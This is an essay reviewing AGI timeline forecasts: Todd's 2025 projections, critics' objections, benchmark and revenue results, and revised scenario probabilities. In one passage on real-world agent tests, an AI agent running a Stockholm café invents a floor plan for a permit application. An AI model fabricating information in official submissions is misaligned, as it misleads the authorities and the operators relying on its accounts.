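During 2025 many forecasts moved away from Todd's. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks individual predictions, found that Amodei, the Metaculus community and several well-known forecasters moved to later dates that year. Todd was the only one it tracked who moved to an earlier date. From January to April 2026, everyone who updated their forecast moved to an earlier date.

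Metaculus forecasts moved later after Todd wrote, then earlier again. Their 25% and 50% dates were 2027 and 2031 when he wrote, and 2029 and 2033 in February 2026. 80,000 Hours added the later dates to the text of the review but left the old ones in the summary table, under an unchanged statement that every group had shortened its estimates "in recent years". By the second half of 2026, Metaculus had a 25% date of March 2028 and a median of November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters, which put the median roughly back where it had been when Todd published.

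The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts more sharply. Its members include Eli Lifland, a leader of Samotsvety. It is best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

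The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. With such AI, a company would do better using AI researchers alone than using the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

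Broader panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts and superforecasters regularly, and Todd joined its panel in August 2025. That November, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that most of the panel's forecasts fell "far short" of AI company leaders' warnings. Only about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

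In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI itself would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

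These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and that most panellists agree it has, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and the 25% date moves to roughly 2042, the figure to compare with Todd's table.

The groups have therefore converged only in part. Superforecasters and experts on the same panel now give similar dates, with superforecasters slightly earlier. But the 25% dates run from 2027 for the AI Futures Project to about 2042 for the expert panel, compared with 2026 to 2047 in Todd's table. Some of the gap is due to timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's estimate. Different definitions don't explain it, because the AI Futures Project's date is about 15 years earlier even though its white-collar milestone requires AI to beat top experts, a higher bar than the panel's 90th-percentile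 professional.

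## How have his projections and his critics' objections held up?

Readers also disputed the main essay's evidence. Many of their objections in spring 2025 were about what AI could not yet do, and these can now be checked against later models. It is too early to tell whether the forecast of AGI by 2030 is right.

### Tests that models once failed

One commenter pointed to leading models' poor results on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Hours after the contest, researchers gave the models its problems and had experts grade the proofs. No model scored above 5%, which seemed to clash with the 25% that OpenAI had reported for o3 on FrontierMath. Todd replied that the researchers had tested o3-mini, a much weaker model that scored only about 10% on FrontierMath. They had also graded whole proofs, not just final answers. In the audio version of the essay, Todd added that Google's Gemini 2.5 had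 since solved about 20% of the olympiad problems.

In 2025, AI was indeed worse at writing proofs than at finding answers, but this weakness did not last. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics, including one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

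Other sceptics preferred ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Ordinary people averaged 60%, and every model scored under 5%. An April 2025 forum post gave these results as its first reason for predicting that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. A reader replied that the test was only weeks old and that its makers had picked tasks that models did badly on. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

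The post's author had said in advance that a high score within a few years would show incremental progress, and that even 100% would not prove a system was AGI. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's score is evidence against the claim that progress was slow, but not against the prediction about 2030.

In an essay criticising 80,000 Hours among others, a cognitive science researcher argued more broadly that benchmark scores exaggerate ability, because training data often contains the questions and models rely on shortcuts. Memorised answers can't explain how models solved problems that nobody had solved before. The researcher also objected that nobody had shown that maths and coding scores predict performance across the rest of human thought, and this objection has held up much better.

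The most technical dispute was about cost. One reader calculated that a GPT-6-sized model would need 10,000 times GPT-4's raw compute and a $360 billion computer system, not the "tens of billions" in the essay. Todd was counting effective compute, which includes better algorithms, and by his figures the system would cost about $60 billion. The reader objected that many algorithmic gains fade as models grow. Todd said this was getting outside his expertise and his role was to synthesise what experts say.

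The question now matters less. In the revised essay, 80,000 Hours reports that the growth of pretraining has slowed somewhat because companies found more effective ways to improve their models. Capabilities rose faster than Todd expected even though pretraining, the first driver he had described, grew more slowly.

### Revenue, bets and a withdrawn study

Readers had also argued that the companies' revenue plans were too modest for firms about to build AGI. One commenter cited Anthropic's projection of $34.5 billion in 2027 as well as OpenAI's plan for 2029. Todd expected AI revenue to grow two- to fourfold a year, mostly through programming, without widespread automation.

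Both revenue plans were far too low. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by 12) reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion, roughly what OpenAI alone had planned for 2029.

The objection therefore relied on a bad forecast, but revenue also reached $100 billion without AGI. The revised essay extrapolates threefold annual growth to $10 trillion around 2030, another hundredfold increase, and suggests that systems earning that much would be close to AGI. The $10 trillion threshold is itself only an order-of-magnitude guess. Wiblin illustrates how badly such extrapolation can go wrong by noting that if Anthropic's growth in early 2026 continued, its revenue would pass current world GDP in 2028.

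Another commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Todd answered that his investments already gave him heavy exposure to them. His financial stake is real, but AI investments can pay off without AGI, so they don't test the same claim as a bet on when AGI will arrive.

The essay's worst piece of evidence was a study reporting that an AI tool had made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials. A reader who worked in the field pointed out that the tool was a specialised model, not a chatbot, and that the 80% applied only to the best tenth of researchers. The overall gains were about 40% more patents and 20% more prototypes. Todd replied that he had written "top" researchers and that 20% more prototypes still sounded meaningful.

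The reader was right to give the study less weight, but neither the reader nor Todd suspected the data. MIT later investigated the paper, said it had "no confidence" in the data or the research, and asked for its withdrawal. Todd removed the study from his essay and added a note explaining why. His case for the four drivers did not depend on it, but it had supplied the essay's only figure for how much AI was speeding up scientists' work.

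### The lull of 2025

Between the essay's publication and Todd's review of his forecasts, opinion swung away from short timelines and back again. In January 2026 80,000 Hours published Wiblin's explanation of why many people had moved to later dates:

- **Limited carry-over.** People had hoped that training on maths and code would also make models good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. Mostly it hadn't.
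- **The cost of thinking.** More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone asks a question.
- **Inefficient training.** Toby Ord, who studies the economics of AI scaling, estimated that reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right.

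These were serious objections to two of Todd's four drivers, but opinion had already begun to change. In December programmers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found they could leave it to work on substantial projects. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, had called agents "slop" in October and expected working ones to take another decade, but in December he said they were transforming his profession.

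In July, Wiblin withdrew much of the argument about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that when an AI succeeded at METR's tasks, its work cost about 3% of what a person's would, even as the tasks grew longer. Ord's estimate also relied on limited data from early models, according to a February update to the January article.

Opinion seems to have changed more than the technology did. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, shows progress speeding up two- to threefold from September 2024 and staying at the faster rate. The pessimism of late 2025 was therefore poor evidence that Todd's trends no longer held. Wiblin made his dates only about a year earlier. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028.

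### How Todd scored his forecasts

Todd's spring 2025 essay included rough projections of what AI could do by the end of 2026. In October 2026 he judged that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He also scored the forecasts he had made since August 2025 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members give numerical forecasts on questions with measurable answers, so the organisers can compare the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public with what happens.

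| Question | Source | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Essay | 50% to nearly perfect by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | LEAP | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | LEAP | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 50% success | Essay | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Over 16 hours by September 2026 |
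| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP | 6 hours by end of 2026 | About 3 hours in September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | LEAP | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised frontier AI revenue | LEAP | $225 billion by end of 2026 | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | LEAP | 7% chance by December 2027 | Happened in 2026 |

Todd became more cautious about FrontierMath between spring and August 2025, and his later forecast was much worse. He had not expected AI to reach 97% until 2030. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

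His forecast about open problems was the furthest off. He gave a 7% probability to an outcome that then occurred. A single event can't refute that probability, but his Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.86 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

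He counts three LEAP forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as far too slow. He discusses the open-problem forecast separately and leaves it out of this count. Two of the three forecasts he counts as within range had not been settled when he wrote.

Todd's six-hour forecast for the 80% time horizon looks less secure than he suggests. He describes it as on track, with a range of about five to nine hours, but a four-month doubling time starting from three hours in September gives about five hours by the end of December, at the bottom of that range. He acknowledges that his revenue forecast may be too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and the revised essay's growth rate of 5.5 times a year would take that to about $167 billion a year later.

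### Why he was too slow, and how others did

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. The first is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. His time horizon projection of six hours was even more conservative. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2024, doubling every seven months gives 5.4 hours after two years, close to his projection, while doubling every four months gives 32 hours.

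The second reason is that benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially while they are low, so going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. Adding five points every six months would give a forecast of 20% after another year, but doubling every six months would give 40%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

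Most other groups did worse. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough in maths, and Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

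Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario also did well, since events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025 provides a check that does not depend on Todd's judgement. The 421 forecasters were mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group slightly overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test, and predicted about half the revenue that companies earned.

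These results show that "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong, at least for benchmarks. They also show that benchmark forecasts are a poor guide to AGI, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the scores no better than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean AGI is closer.

Todd's review of his own forecasts has other limits. Some of his informal projections were very wide ranges, and he decided afterwards what counted as on track. Most of his forecasts also depended on the same guess about the overall speed of progress, so they were not independent tests. He publishes his worst misses, which makes the review more credible, but it is evidence about his short-term forecasts, not about AGI by 2030.

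### What still supports the sceptics

Todd's largest errors were in maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer. The sceptics' strongest argument was always about other kinds of work. In a June newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) contrasted diagnosing a patient, which AI could already do, with guiding that patient through six months of treatment, which is closer to what most jobs require.

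Reliability is still a problem even in software. The best models' time horizon is over 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. Wiblin relays METR's rule of thumb that, at the task length where an AI succeeds half the time, it always completes about a third of tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Letting the AI try again helps only with the middle third, so a company would still need people for the tasks it never completes.

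The results were weaker in real businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A San Francisco shop run by another agent went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Wiblin calls the café a partial success because it operates and serves coffee, and he points out that most new cafés run by people fail too. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model completed everything required in only about 3% of tasks.

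Results on the Remote Labor Index are more encouraging. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents still fall short on most projects, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only on tidy tests. However, a freelance project is simpler than a permanent job, which involves colleagues, changing priorities and years of context. Wiblin points out that no test yet shows whether the gap between tidy and messy work is closing.

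Todd and the sceptics agree that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. The sceptics treat this as a sign that AGI is far off. Todd had predicted it, writing that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", because companies take time to adopt new tools and AI might speed up AI research first. The lack of large economic effects fits both views, but will count more heavily against Todd's if it lasts several more years.

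### The revised estimate

In spring 2025 Todd put roughly even odds on transformative AI by around 2030. The October 2026 revision replaces his two scenarios with three, assuming no major pause in development:

- **Fast (40%):** AI has transformative effects within the next few years, perhaps as soon as 2027.
- **Medium (30%):** progress starts to slow around 2029, but transformative AI still arrives before 2036.
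- **Other outcomes (30%):** these include a long period in which AI automates many tasks but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

80,000 Hours also now puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Todd seems to have become less confident about an early date while AI was beating his expectations. The revised essay does not explain this, but the new scenarios account for at least part of it. In 2025 he mentioned that a gradual slowdown or a conflict over Taiwan could push AGI into the early 2030s, but he gave such cases no separate probability. Some of them probably counted towards the 50% for "around 2030", and they now belong to the medium scenario.

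Nineteen months have also passed without transformative AI. If a 50% chance is spread at a constant rate from March 2025 to the end of 2030, the remaining chance would now be about 40%. Todd did not assume a constant rate, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how his estimate for each remaining year could rise while the total stayed the same or fell.

AI improved at maths and coding faster than Todd expected, but he and his critics had already agreed that it would do well in those areas. He still considers messy, long-term work the main obstacle, and the evidence on it is mixed. He says that the new probabilities could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so a change from 50% to 40% means little.

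His expectations for what happens if AI is not transformative by around 2030 have changed more. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance to a single scenario of slower progress. He now gives a 30% chance to transformative AI still arriving by the mid-2030s, and only 30% to everything else.
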